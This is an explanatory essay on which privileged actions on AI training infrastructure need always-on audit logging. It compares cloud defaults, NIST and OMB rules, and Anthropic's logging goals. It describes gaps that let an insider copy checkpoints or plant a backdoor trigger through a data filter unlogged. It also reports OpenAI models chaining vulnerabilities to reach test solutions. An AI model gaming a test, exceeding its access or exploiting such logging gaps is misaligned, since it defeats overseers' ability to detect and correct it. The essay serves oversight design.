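# Which privileged administrative actions on AI training infrastructure should always be logged

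## Privileged actions on AI infrastructure and how they are recorded

Training and running a large AI model depend on shared systems: clusters of specialised processors, storage for data and the model itself, code repositories, and services that answer users' requests. Most people who use these systems can do little more than submit work and read their own results. A smaller group of people, and some programs, hold administrative rights. A privileged action is one that requires rights ordinary users lack, such as changing permissions, editing a live training run, or copying the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so copying these files can matter as much as any other administrative action.

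An audit log is a time-ordered record of who did what to which resource, from where, and with what result. Always-on logging records every instance of an action, and the people whose actions it records cannot switch it off. Selective logging runs only when someone turns it on, or covers only some users, resources, fields or samples. People disagree about which privileged actions need always-on logging, and much of the disagreement depends on where in the stack an action happens.

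### The layers and who administers them

Identity, meaning the directory of accounts and their permissions, comes first because it controls access to everything else. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They use Azure's directory service and an in-house service called AccessManager, which sends each access request to the approvers set by policy. A second person must approve access to storage that holds weights (multi-party authorisation), and that access expires unless someone renews it. Identity administrators can create accounts and change these rules.

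The job scheduler decides which work runs on which machines. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster, with role-based permissions and rules that limit what a job may do on the machine and the network. A cluster administrator can usually start, stop or alter anyone's run. Jobs run on accelerator nodes, the servers that carry the AI chips. Infrastructure engineers typically have root access to these nodes, which gives them unrestricted rights over the machine and is generally enough to read the weights out of memory during training.

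Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state that a run saves at intervals. Storage administrators decide who may read them, and the many readers include researchers, evaluation teams, and service accounts, which are identities that programs use. Code and configuration are kept in repositories and in the pipelines that build and deploy them. At OpenAI, a merge into the deployment branch needs multi-party approval, and the pipeline reapplies the expected infrastructure settings, usually several times a day. Repository and pipeline administrators can often change the approval rule.

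A model registry is a catalogue of model versions, typically the best ones, from which a company picks what to deploy. Machine-learning platform engineers usually manage it. Serving systems run the chosen model for users. Deployment engineers can swap the model's weights, edit its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) or disable a safety filter.

The lowest layer is hardware management. Small controllers on the server boards can restart a machine or replace its firmware regardless of what the operating system is doing. Data-centre technicians hold these rights, and in a rented facility they work for the cloud provider or its contractors. This division of responsibility is changing in places. Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security to the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It said it did so because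 it was building its own data centres and making more use of bare-metal machines, which run without a cloud provider's virtualisation layer.

A list of administrators by layer still undercounts the people with power over the system, because access to one layer often gives access to another. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and his team at IBM carried out with clients' consent. In one, a data scientist's notebook (an interactive coding environment) contained the plain-text password to the server hosting the model registry. In another, the testers edited a project file in a code repository, and automation pulled the change onto a training machine and ran it. Neither attack required a formal administrative role at the layer where the damage occurred.

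### Control plane and data plane

Cloud providers sort actions into two groups. Control-plane actions create, configure and grant access to resources, while data-plane actions read and write what the resources hold. AWS's *Logging management events* lists attaching a permission policy to a role, creating a subnet and setting up logging as control-plane operations. AWS's *Logging data events* lists reading, writing and deleting stored files as data-plane operations. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* classifies changing the access policy of a key vault (a store for passwords and encryption keys) as a control-plane operation and taking a secret out of the vault as a data-plane operation.

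In practice the border is inconsistent. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, actions that modify configuration go in the Admin Activity log, while *reads* of configuration go in the Data Access log, together with reads and writes of the customer's data. Looking up who can open a checkpoint store and changing who can open it are therefore recorded in different logs. AWS treats the use of an encryption key to decrypt something as a control-plane event, although decryption is usually a step in reading data.

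Both planes consist of calls to a provider's interfaces, so the cloud audit log misses actions that don't use those interfaces. If an engineer with a shell on an accelerator node copies a checkpoint from the local disk, the log will contain no entry for the copy. Detecting it requires either a recorder on the node or session recording, which captures everything an administrator types and sees during a login. Kubernetes also has its own audit log with its own settings, so a complete account of what one person did in an afternoon may be spread across four or five systems.

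### What a log entry contains

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* probably has the most detailed public field list of the big cloud providers' guides. CloudTrail is AWS's logging service. The fields below are the ones an investigator would check first.

| Question | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | `userIdentity` | The kind of identity and the credentials behind the request |
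| When? | `eventTime` | The time, in UTC, at which the request finished |
| What? | `eventSource`, `eventName` | The service and the action requested |
| To which resource? | `resources`, `requestParameters` | The resource's identifier and owner, and the details sent with the request |
| From where? | `sourceIPAddress`, `userAgent` | The network address, and the tool: web console, command line or another service |
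| With what result? | `errorCode`, `errorMessage`, `responseElements` | Any error; for changes, what the service returned |
| Which entry? | `eventID`, `requestID` | Identifiers for matching this entry with others |

Temporary credentials are common in cloud systems. For these, the "who" field also shows how the caller obtained them, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. This helps trace a borrowed role back to the account that borrowed it.

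None of the fields in the table records why an action was taken. An entry can show that an account changed a policy at 14:02 from a certain address, but the ticket or approval that would explain the change is kept in a separate system, such as OpenAI's AccessManager. The response field is also empty for reads, so those entries record the request but not what it returned.

### One engineer and one checkpoint

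Suppose a company keeps its checkpoints in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, where files sit in containers called buckets. An engineer is allowed to administer the bucket but not to read the files in it. She changes the bucket's access policy to let her own account read them, downloads a checkpoint, and then restores the old policy.

The first and third steps are `PutBucketPolicy` calls, and both leave log entries under default settings. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* lists this call among the bucket-level operations that CloudTrail logs without any configuration and shows for the last 90 days. But each file she downloads requires a `GetObject` call, which is a data event, and CloudTrail logs data events only if someone has turned them on, at extra charge.

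So the default record has two entries, perhaps forty minutes apart, which show that the engineer gave herself access and later removed it. The entries would be the same whether she copied the whole model, looked at one small file, or gave herself access by mistake and corrected it. If someone had turned on data events for the bucket, there would also be an entry for each file request, with her identity, the file's name, the time and the network address. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security guidance, recommends turning on data events for buckets with sensitive or business-critical data. Google Cloud and Azure have similar defaults for these three steps.

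If anything, the example understates how much the default settings miss, because the engineer had to grant herself access. A researcher who already has permission to read checkpoints, as many do, skips the first and third steps, and the default record has no entry for her download.

Encryption can partly close the gap. If the company encrypts its checkpoints with a key that it manages through AWS's key service, reading a file generally involves a decryption call, which CloudTrail logs by default as a management event. The entry shows that the key was used at about the time of the read, though caching can make several reads share one call. S3's basic encryption uses keys that Amazon manages and gives the customer no such record. The volume of these entries makes them tempting to exclude. By AWS's figures, `Decrypt` and similar high-volume calls make up more than 99 per cent of key-service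 events, and its guide explains how to exclude them from a trail, the stream of entries that a customer configures for long-term storage.

Google Cloud generates no audit logs for publicly available resources. If the engineer made the files public instead of giving herself access, the policy change would be logged, but the downloads would not, even if the company had paid for Data Access logging.

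### Three senses of "mandatory"

A mandatory log can mean one that nobody can switch off. Google Cloud's Admin Activity log is mandatory in this sense because customers cannot disable it, exclude entries from it or prevent their storage. Customers also cannot change or delete entries in Microsoft's Azure activity log. On AWS, an administrator can exclude management events from a trail, which is the customer's long-term copy, but such exclusions don't affect the built-in 90-day history of those events.

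A log can also be mandatory because the organisation's own policy requires it. Anthropic aims to move by January 1, 2027 towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and AI systems that search those records for signs of trouble. This is a dated goal, which is weaker than a standing rule, and Anthropic notes that its roadmap may change. Finally, a log can be mandatory because a statute or regulation requires it, in which case a regulator or court can penalise its absence.

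A logging policy, a legal requirement and a technical means of recording can each exist without the others. A company can sincerely adopt a policy that every checkpoint read must be logged while a dozen administrators still have permission to turn off data events. Conversely, the two `PutBucketPolicy` entries are recorded whether or not the company has a logging policy, but they expire after 90 days unless it arranges to keep them. A law could also require a record that no available system produces. An argument for one kind of obligation therefore does not by itself establish the need for the others.

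### Logged and still lost

A log entry can be useless by the time someone looks for it, most simply because it has expired. If a company learns in June of a copy made in January, AWS's default history will no longer show either policy change, and a record will remain only if someone had already set up a trail.

Shared accounts can hide who took an action even when the log entry is accurate. The "who" field identifies a credential, and investigators have to infer the person from it. That inference fails if three engineers use one administrator login, or if engineers borrow the service account used to run training jobs. AI agents that work under their operators' credentials are a newer source of the same problem.

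Log entries can also omit fields. By default, AWS leaves out the details of a request when they exceed 100 kilobytes. If a user from another account grants access to an S3 file by e-mail address, the bucket owner's copy of the entry shows that a permissions call took place but not the grantee or the grant, according to AWS. Google Cloud replaces the caller's network address with "private" for calls between its own services inside its production network, and may redact the e-mail address of a person whose attempt to read something failed for lack of permission. Some of these omissions protect privacy, but they make it harder for an investigator to find out who was probing a checkpoint store.

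Logs can also record actions in too little detail. Mitiga, a cloud-security firm, complained in an advisory that Google's storage logs did not distinguish between kinds of access to a file, so theft could look like the thousands of reads that normal work produces. Google may have changed the format since. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, the audit logs also omit changes made by the lifecycle feature, which can delete old files automatically under a set rule. An administrator who destroys checkpoints through such a rule leaves no entry for the deletions themselves.

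The systems that collect log entries can also fail or fall behind. CloudTrail has a field for late additions, and the listed reasons include network delays and service outages, though AWS describes outages that prevent logging as exceptionally rare. Microsoft says Azure's entries usually become available 3 to 20 minutes after the event, which is long enough for a fast download to finish before anyone is alerted. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* warns that entries in CloudTrail's files are in no particular order, so an analyst has to use the time stamps to reconstruct the sequence of grant, read and removal. Recorders that run on the accelerator nodes are more exposed still, because anyone with root on the node can generally stop them.

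### Who might misuse the access

The value of logging these actions depends on whom the organization is trying to catch. An outsider using stolen credentials appears in the log as the employee who owns them. Hawkins lists file shares, internal wikis, public code repositories and phishing among the usual sources of stolen credentials. Mooney, in *Abusing AI infrastructure*, describes attackers who collected login keys and cloud keys from a cluster that its owners had left open to the internet.

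The other threats are insiders, meaning anyone who misuses legitimate access. An employee who steals has permission for much of what he does, so his reads look like ordinary work. A saboteur wants to alter the model and leave it in place, and the important log entry may be a small change to data or configuration made months before the model misbehaves.

An administrator who also runs the logs can stop, edit or delete the record of their own actions. A senior leader may never touch the system, but can instruct a subordinate to act or loosen the approval rules. The log entries will then show authorised people taking authorised actions.

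The customer's own logs don't cover the cloud provider's staff, who work at a lower layer of the system. Google Cloud offers a separate log, Access Transparency, which records what its staff do when they access customers' content, but customers have to rely on Google to make that log complete.

The last threat is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by issuing commands and calling tools. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models chained together vulnerabilities to get at the test's solutions. The vulnerabilities were in OpenAI's own research environment and in the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments more, restricting internet access and adding further controls on access to model weights.

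## The case for recording everything

Investigators would need different log entries for each of these threats. They would look for reads of the weights to catch a thief, old edits to data or configuration to catch a saboteur, and changes to the approval rules to catch a senior leader. Choosing in advance which actions to record therefore means guessing who the culprit will be.

The alternative to guessing is to always log every privileged action, whoever or whatever takes it. An entry showing which account read which checkpoint, and when, is enough for most purposes, so this doesn't require storing the checkpoint's contents or recording every staff member's sessions.

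### Questions that come up later

Suppose that in March an engineer edits the filter that removes unwanted documents from a company's training data. The two-line edit lets in a few hundred documents that would teach a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The company trains a model on the data in May and releases the model in July. In October a customer discovers the phrase by accident.

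The investigators will want to know who edited the filter, which training runs used the filtered data, whether anyone restarted a run from an older checkpoint, and whether anyone changed the tests that should have caught the behaviour. In March, few of these actions would have ranked among the most dangerous. Engineers edit filters all the time, and reading data is most of what training jobs do. To choose the right actions to log, the company would have had to foresee this particular sabotage.

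The company can also delete entries that turn out to be useless, but it can't go back to March and create one it never recorded. Most of the argument for complete recording rests on this difference, which holds here only if the company keeps its entries well beyond AWS's default 90 days.

### Exceptions and samples

Administrators usually know what their systems log, because they configured the logging or can look up the settings. An insider can therefore use any standing exception to avoid being logged. For example, a company that leaves decryption calls out of its long-term logs may lose its only lasting record of who read an encrypted checkpoint.

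Random sampling creates no permanent exemptions from logging, but it is a poor way to reconstruct a sequence of actions. If a system records each action independently with probability *p*, and the misuse takes *k* actions, the chance of recording at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of recording all of them is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.1, the company has about a 27 per cent chance of recording at least one of the three steps in the earlier checkpoint example (grant, download, restore) and a 0.1 per cent chance of recording all three. A researcher who already has permission and needs only one download has a 90 per cent chance of leaving no entry.

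Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of the company's former safety goals, provides a small piece of practical evidence for full coverage. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. To do this, it began signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes), and this revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". A check on one per cent of the traffic would probably have missed it. The evidence is limited because signing outputs is not the same as logging administrators' actions, and the fault was harmless.

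### Checking that the rule holds

An auditor can test a rule such as "log every read of a checkpoint" by reading a checkpoint herself and looking for the entry. She can also compare the number of files the storage system served with the number of read entries, and ask about any difference. But if the rule is "log high-risk reads", she has to decide whether each missing read was high-risk, and the people best placed to advise her are often the administrators she is auditing.

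Investigators can also learn from the absence of entries in a complete log. If the storage system logs every read of a checkpoint and has no entries for Tuesday night, nobody copied the file through that system that night. This could clear an employee under suspicion, or show that a break-in did less damage than the company feared. With a selective log, the absence of entries might mean only that nobody had turned on logging. Even a complete log of storage reads can't rule out copies made from a node's local disk.

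Simple rules matter more when outsiders do the checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They will know the company's systems less well than its engineers do, so if a rule had many exceptions, they would have to rely on those engineers to explain each one.

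### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's goal of having central records by January 2027 is the clearest published example of this approach. Anthropic wants to prevent theft and sabotage of its models, and to know that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated their training. It also wants to be sure that training follows Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes the character and principles it intends its models to have. These purposes need different records. For example, a list of the data and rewards used in a training run is little help in investigating a theft, but it is the first thing to examine when checking a model against the Constitution. One broad set of records can serve both purposes, which makes its cost easier to justify.

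Anthropic's earlier aim was narrower. In October 2024 it set out security plans, which it described as non-binding, to store "major security-centric log sources" centrally, automate alerts on access to critical assets, and use fake model weights as bait for intruders (Anthropic, policy updates page, 2026). In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard it was then applying.

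By July 2026, Anthropic planned to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities". The plan appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AI systems would search the logs for security threats, concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders, and training processes or data that conflict with Anthropic's Constitution. Anthropic also recommends that, at this level of capability, the whole industry adopt controls or monitoring that even a company's chief executive and most privileged engineers could not bypass.

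The roadmap goal is weaker than the policy. Its heading is "Moving toward" an eyes-on-everything state, while the policy text uses the word "Achieve". Anthropic could make real progress by January, count the roadmap goal as met, and still lack the complete logs that the policy describes.

The policy lists the logging plan among the measures for one capability threshold, automated research and development. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future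 models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones.

The timing of such a decision is debatable. Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past an early-warning threshold. Logs don't cover events from before they were turned on, so a company that waits for the threshold before it starts recording may lose the months that investigators later care about most. The fixed date in Anthropic's roadmap partly addresses this problem.

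Progress towards the goal is hard to judge from outside. The roadmap's list of updates up to October 19, 2026, has no entry for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, covering automated checks after the fact, monitoring during training and evaluations, and limitations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes a measure of how well the company oversees AI agents' actions on its systems.

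Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, which may make logging easier because there are fewer access points to cover. To judge progress toward the goal, an outsider would want to know what share of critical activities, by both people and AI agents, now has central records.

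Other developers have published material on related practices. OpenAI's account of its research clusters covers approvals for access to the weights. A record of approvals shows that someone received access, while complete recording would also show what they did with it. Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers can't turn off configuration logs, so the no-exceptions rule applies to that one class of action, but outsiders can't infer from this how much either company records of its own model development.

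### What counts as critical

Even Anthropic's plan is limited to "all critical" activities, so someone still has to decide which activities are critical. That person can be wrong in the same way as someone listing dangerous actions. The March filter edit might not have counted as critical.

A system's importance is also a poor guide to the harm someone can do through it. A company ranking its activities by importance could easily have put data scientists' notebooks near the bottom, but Hawkins's team got the password to the model registry's server from one of those notebooks.

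The best reply is probably to reverse the burden of proof. Every activity on the training and deployment systems would count as critical unless someone outside the administrators' team had approved a written exclusion, and changes to the list of exclusions would also be logged. People would still have to judge what to exclude, but forgetting about a system would lead to too much recording instead of too little, and an investigator could see who left something out and when.

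### Objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that nothing obliges Anthropic to do any of this. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reviewed version 3.0, which already contained the goal, and concluded, "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Anthropic can change the contents at any time and decides for itself whether its arguments for safety are strong enough, so in his view everything depends on trust. Anthropic concedes part of this, as version 3.4 still calls the roadmap goals public goals and "not hard commitments".

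Anthropic's defence is that a public goal with a date puts pressure on the many departments that have to cooperate. It also promises to discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports and, at the automated-research threshold, to publish the status of the logging plan, subject to outside review. Its record on other goals is mixed. It finished one on testing its safeguards almost three months early, postponed the first phase of a secure-infrastructure project from May to September, and retired a goal on upholding the Constitution while it reconsidered which goals were useful. So Mowshowitz seems right that nobody outside the company should count on complete records existing in 2027. That is a reason to want a firmer obligation, but it doesn't weaken the argument for making the records. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to go ahead with these measures, though he thinks they miss the main danger of automated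 research, which is that AI capabilities could grow faster than people can handle.

Complete logs may yield very few discoveries from a large volume of entries, but a company that keeps making them can cut back on reading them and change its mind later. Anthropic made a similar change with a review of its training data. As part of the retired Constitution goal, it reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards (post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour). The review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, and the company stopped running it routinely. It later ran the review again on a sample of training data, which it could do only because it still had the data.

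Some leaks never pass through a system that keeps logs, such as when an engineer explains a training method to a competitor over dinner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 attack vectors, in nine categories, through which companies could lose the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It argues that cyber controls alone are insufficient because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some insights.

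This limit is serious for know-how but much smaller for weights. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, insights generally can't be isolated as a single digital artifact the way weights can. Nobody can memorize a model's weights and pass them on in conversation. A thief has to copy files or carry off hardware, and a saboteur has to change something on a machine, so in principle there is an action to record. Even for know-how, a list of the people who opened the relevant documents would narrow the list of suspects.

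The RAND report also treats compartmentalisation, which means limiting where complete insights are kept and who can see them, as the central principle for protecting insights. Better logging could make this harder, because central records of all critical development work bring together traces of what each team is doing. A company can reduce the danger by storing only names, times and file identifiers, which are mostly enough to trace a theft or a change of permissions. But checking whether training data fit the Constitution requires the data themselves, so that part of Anthropic's plan would give whoever runs the central analysis access to some of the company's most sensitive material.

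## The case for a required core with the rest chosen by risk

Most security standards and cloud products require records of a short list of actions. The owner of each system decides what else to log and justifies the decision.

The main argument for this approach is that some logging decisions depend on knowledge only the system's owner has. A standard for every kind of computer system can safely treat permission changes as important, because they matter as much on a hospital database as on a training cluster. Reads are harder to judge in general. Reading a checkpoint could be the theft of a model, while reading a public dataset is almost never worth investigating, and only the owner knows which files are which. Logging selectively also gives analysts less to search and leaves the company with fewer copies of sensitive material to protect. The owner will sometimes choose badly, but has to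 write the choice down, so someone else can challenge it.

### The 1985 criteria

This compromise is at least forty years old. In December 1985 the US Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, often called the Orange Book, to grade the security of computer systems. A system graded C2 or higher had to be able to record logins, the opening and deletion of files, and the actions of operators, administrators and security officers. Each entry had to show the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. The administrator also had to be able to choose which individual users to audit.

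These requirements covered what a product must be *able* to record, and the site that ran it decided what to switch on. A vendor could pass the evaluation and sell the system to a customer who left most of the auditing off. The criteria also let an administrator choose whom to watch, even though the administrator's own actions were on the list of things worth recording.

### Three NIST controls

The best-known modern version is in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies have to apply it, but an AI company generally follows it only if its own policy or a contract requires it.

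The control called AU-2 covers the choice of events. An organisation applying it to a checkpoint store would go through five steps:

1. List the types of event the store *can* log, such as permission changes, reads, writes, deletions and refused requests.
2. Consult the other people who will need the records, such as incident responders and lawyers.
3. Choose which types to log, and how often or in what situations. The company might log every permission change, every read of its newest model, and reads of older models only when they come from outside the cluster.
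4. Write down why the chosen types are adequate for investigating an incident afterwards.
5. Review the choice at an interval that the organisation sets.

Under AU-12, the organisation decides which components must be able to produce log entries, which might include the storage service, the job scheduler and the accelerator nodes, and names the people who may select event types on each one. The components then generate entries for everything chosen in the third step of AU-2. Each entry must contain at least the details set out in another control, AU-3: what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who was involved.

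AC-6(9) requires the organisation to log the execution of privileged functions and has no blank for the owner to fill in, so it comes closest to a required core. NIST groups its controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. AU-2 and AU-12 are in all three, and AC-6(9) is in the moderate and high ones.

What must always be logged then depends on what counts as a privileged function. NIST's examples, given under the neighbouring control AC-6(10), include disabling or altering security controls, creating accounts, checking system integrity and managing encryption keys. The engineer in the earlier example clearly executed a privileged function when she rewrote a bucket's access policy so that she could read a checkpoint. A researcher who already had permission and downloaded the same file arguably did not, so his download would appear in the log only if the company had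 put checkpoint reads on its AU-2 list.

An auditor can test the written rationale against a scenario, such as a stolen checkpoint or a poisoned data filter, by asking which of the chosen log entries would reveal it. This partly answers the complaint that selection is guesswork, because the guesses must be stated and can be challenged before an incident.

AU-2 requires the owner to justify why the list of logged events is adequate, but not to defend each omission. A company could write a sensible justification that covers logins and permission changes and never mentions checkpoint reads. Under the opposite rule, which treats every activity as critical until someone approves its exclusion, the company would have to state in writing that it had decided not to log those reads. The two rules may produce the same log for systems that people remember, but only the second covers a system that everyone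 forgot.

### A longer federal list and its repeal

The US government has tried a much longer required core. In August 2021, after attackers broke into federal agencies through a compromised update to SolarWinds network software, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-21-31. It listed the types of logs agencies had to keep, ranked them by criticality, and graded each agency on a four-tier scale.

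| Tier | Requirements the agency meets | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Not all of those of highest criticality | None |
| EL1, basic | Those of highest criticality | One year |
| EL2, intermediate | Those of highest and intermediate criticality | 18 months |
| EL3, advanced | Those at every level of criticality | Two years |

Agencies had to keep most types of log for 12 months in storage they could search at once, then for another 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. AWS's default history covers about a tenth of that 30-month total.

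OMB rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect on May 22, 2026, through M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes the new approach as more risk-based. Each agency's security chief must submit a logging plan built around monitoring events continuously and investigating attacks.

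The change from M-21-31 to M-26-14 removed the detailed catalogue of log types but kept a required core. PubKGroup's *Pentagon touts $80M in DOGE cuts but public receipts don't add up*, a contracting-news page that also covers the new memorandum, lists user identity, privilege changes and infrastructure changes among the things agencies' logs must still capture. Entries must stay searchable for six months and retrievable for 12. GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* quotes OMB's explanation that some of the old requirements, particularly keeping vast quantities of data without clear use, "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* adds that formats were inconsistent and that older systems didn't fit neatly into the tiers. Both companies sell services or software to agencies that have to comply, though a log storage vendor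 has little obvious reason to criticize a rule that made its customers store more.

The replacement is still being phased in. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published the accompanying technical guide on August 20, 2026. Agencies had 90 days from that date to submit their plans and have 320 days, until July 2027, to reach the advanced level. Barmettler describes the guide as a decision framework that mandates no particular technology.

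The US government withdrew its long list of required logs within five years and went back to a short required core, letting agencies choose the rest. This is evidence for the risk-based view, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI developers. OMB was writing for many agencies with old and varied systems. A leading AI company has a modest number of clusters, most of them new, and a few kinds of file that matter more than the rest, so a fixed list would be easier to write and follow. Politics also played some part in the repeal. CyberScoop reports that the White House presented the repeal as a cut in red tape, and places it among President Trump's other revisions of his predecessor's cybersecurity guidance.

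Neither memorandum was written for a company's own training systems. M-26-14 covers systems "operated by third parties on the agency's behalf", as quoted by PubKGroup, which could include a cloud provider's. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) reports that the memorandum excludes national security systems and those of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Classified AI work for the Pentagon would therefore fall outside it. The guide is optional for everyone else, though Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use it as a benchmark.

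### What the products record by default

An engineer who sets up a training cluster in a rented cloud starts with the provider's choices, whatever standard the company follows on paper.

Google Cloud writes Admin Activity logs and System Event logs, which cover changes made by its own software, even if the customer disables the logging service's interface. Policy Denied logs, which record requests refused under a security policy, are on by default, but the customer pays to store them and can filter them out. Data Access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, a data-analysis service, because, Google says, audit logs "can be quite large". The optional logs also cover calls to Google Cloud's MCP servers, which let AI agents operate its services.

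On AWS, a new trail records every management event, including those that only read a configuration. For data events, the customer must add each resource type by hand from a list of more than a hundred. The list covers reads of stored files, requests to models and safety filters on Bedrock (AWS's service for running AI models), and block-by-block reads of disk snapshots. Snapshot reads are easy to overlook, but an administrator with no access to the checkpoint bucket might still be able to copy a snapshot of a disk that held a checkpoint.

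A customer can also set a trail to record only write events, meaning those that change something. AWS classes decryption as a read and disabling or deleting a key as a write, so this trail would record the deletion of the key to the checkpoints but not its use to decrypt them.

Kubernetes leaves more to the operator, who writes an audit policy as an ordered list of rules. Each rule picks out certain requests, by user, resource or type of action, and assigns them one of four levels of detail. The first rule that matches a request decides its level. If the operator supplies no policy, Kubernetes writes no audit log. The levels would have these effects when an engineer edits the settings of a training job:

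| Level | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| `None` | There is no entry |
| `Metadata` | Her account, the time, the job's name and the type of request |
| `Request` | The same, plus the edit as she submitted it |
| `RequestResponse` | The same, plus the job's definition as the cluster returned it |

At the `Metadata` level, someone investigating sabotage would learn that the engineer changed the job but not what she changed. But logging more detail can be less safe. The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation keeps requests for passwords and keys at `Metadata` because a higher level would copy them into the log. At every level, the log covers only requests to the cluster's control interface, so it can show that an engineer opened a shell in a training container but not what she did there.

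The gap in the earlier checkpoint example therefore exists on both clouds. The required core records when someone is given power over the weights, but the owner decides whether to record when that power is used.

### Guidance written for AI

Standards for AI systems could correct this by naming the reads that matter, but the existing general standards don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used ones, including SP 800-53, and concluded that they were not designed with AI training in mind. They don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, and the field has no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the manipulation of a checkpoint. A company filling in the blank in AU-2 therefore has no list of AI events to copy.

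The foundation advises starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and treating the systems that store checkpoints as high-privilege. If access to the checkpoint store is a privilege, then reading from it is arguably a privileged function, and AC-6(9) would require the company to log the researcher's download as well as the engineer's policy change. The company would have expanded its required core by changing a definition, without adding a control.

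NIST has since published a draft of its own, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239). In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and list the threats that the differences create. They count AI agents as insiders, along with employees, contractors and administrators. Their logging recommendations go further than AU-2. They argue that audits based on occasional snapshots are inadequate for systems that change all the time, and that operators need "automated, real-time logging at every data touchpoint". They also want records that follow data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights, and detailed reports on administrative access.

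Read literally, this passage is closer to complete recording than to a core with choices. But it appears in the draft's account of challenges, and the later section on solutions is vaguer. That section recommends strong monitoring and logging, suggests using the history of who accessed data and models to detect anomalies, and calls for human approval before a model goes into production. Its most specific logging advice is that operators should log customers' queries and the model's answers, to catch people who copy a model by training another on its output. The draft never lists the administrative events to record, so an auditor could not use it to decide whether a company's log was complete.

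The draft is also preliminary, and private companies are free to ignore it. NIST released it on July 27, 2026 and took comments until September 25, and no later version appears to have followed. Guo and Tomlinson describe their work as a foundation for future guidelines. However, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that procurement rules or contracts may incorporate the document once NIST finishes it, as happened with SP 800-53, which began as NIST guidance and became a requirement in federal contracts.

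*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) adds requirements to controls from ten families in SP 800-53, but not to any from Audit and Accountability, the family that contains AU-2 and AU-12. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a grade of protection meant to defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers.

The omission is understandable because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, and a company can change its logging settings much faster. According to the draft, SL5 will need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and the complete version will build on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. The audit controls would presumably come with those requirements. Until then, a company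 could follow the draft exactly and still have no stated rule about logging checkpoint reads.

The draft does base some logging on risk. Visitors and staff without the highest clearance need a constant escort in the secure zones, and the company must log everything they do there. Monitoring of employees increases with the sensitivity of their access, from account auditing and periodic criminal checks at the lowest tier to intensive monitoring of system use at the highest. This is close to the selective auditing of 1985, except that written tiers, rather than an administrator, now determine who is monitored more closely.

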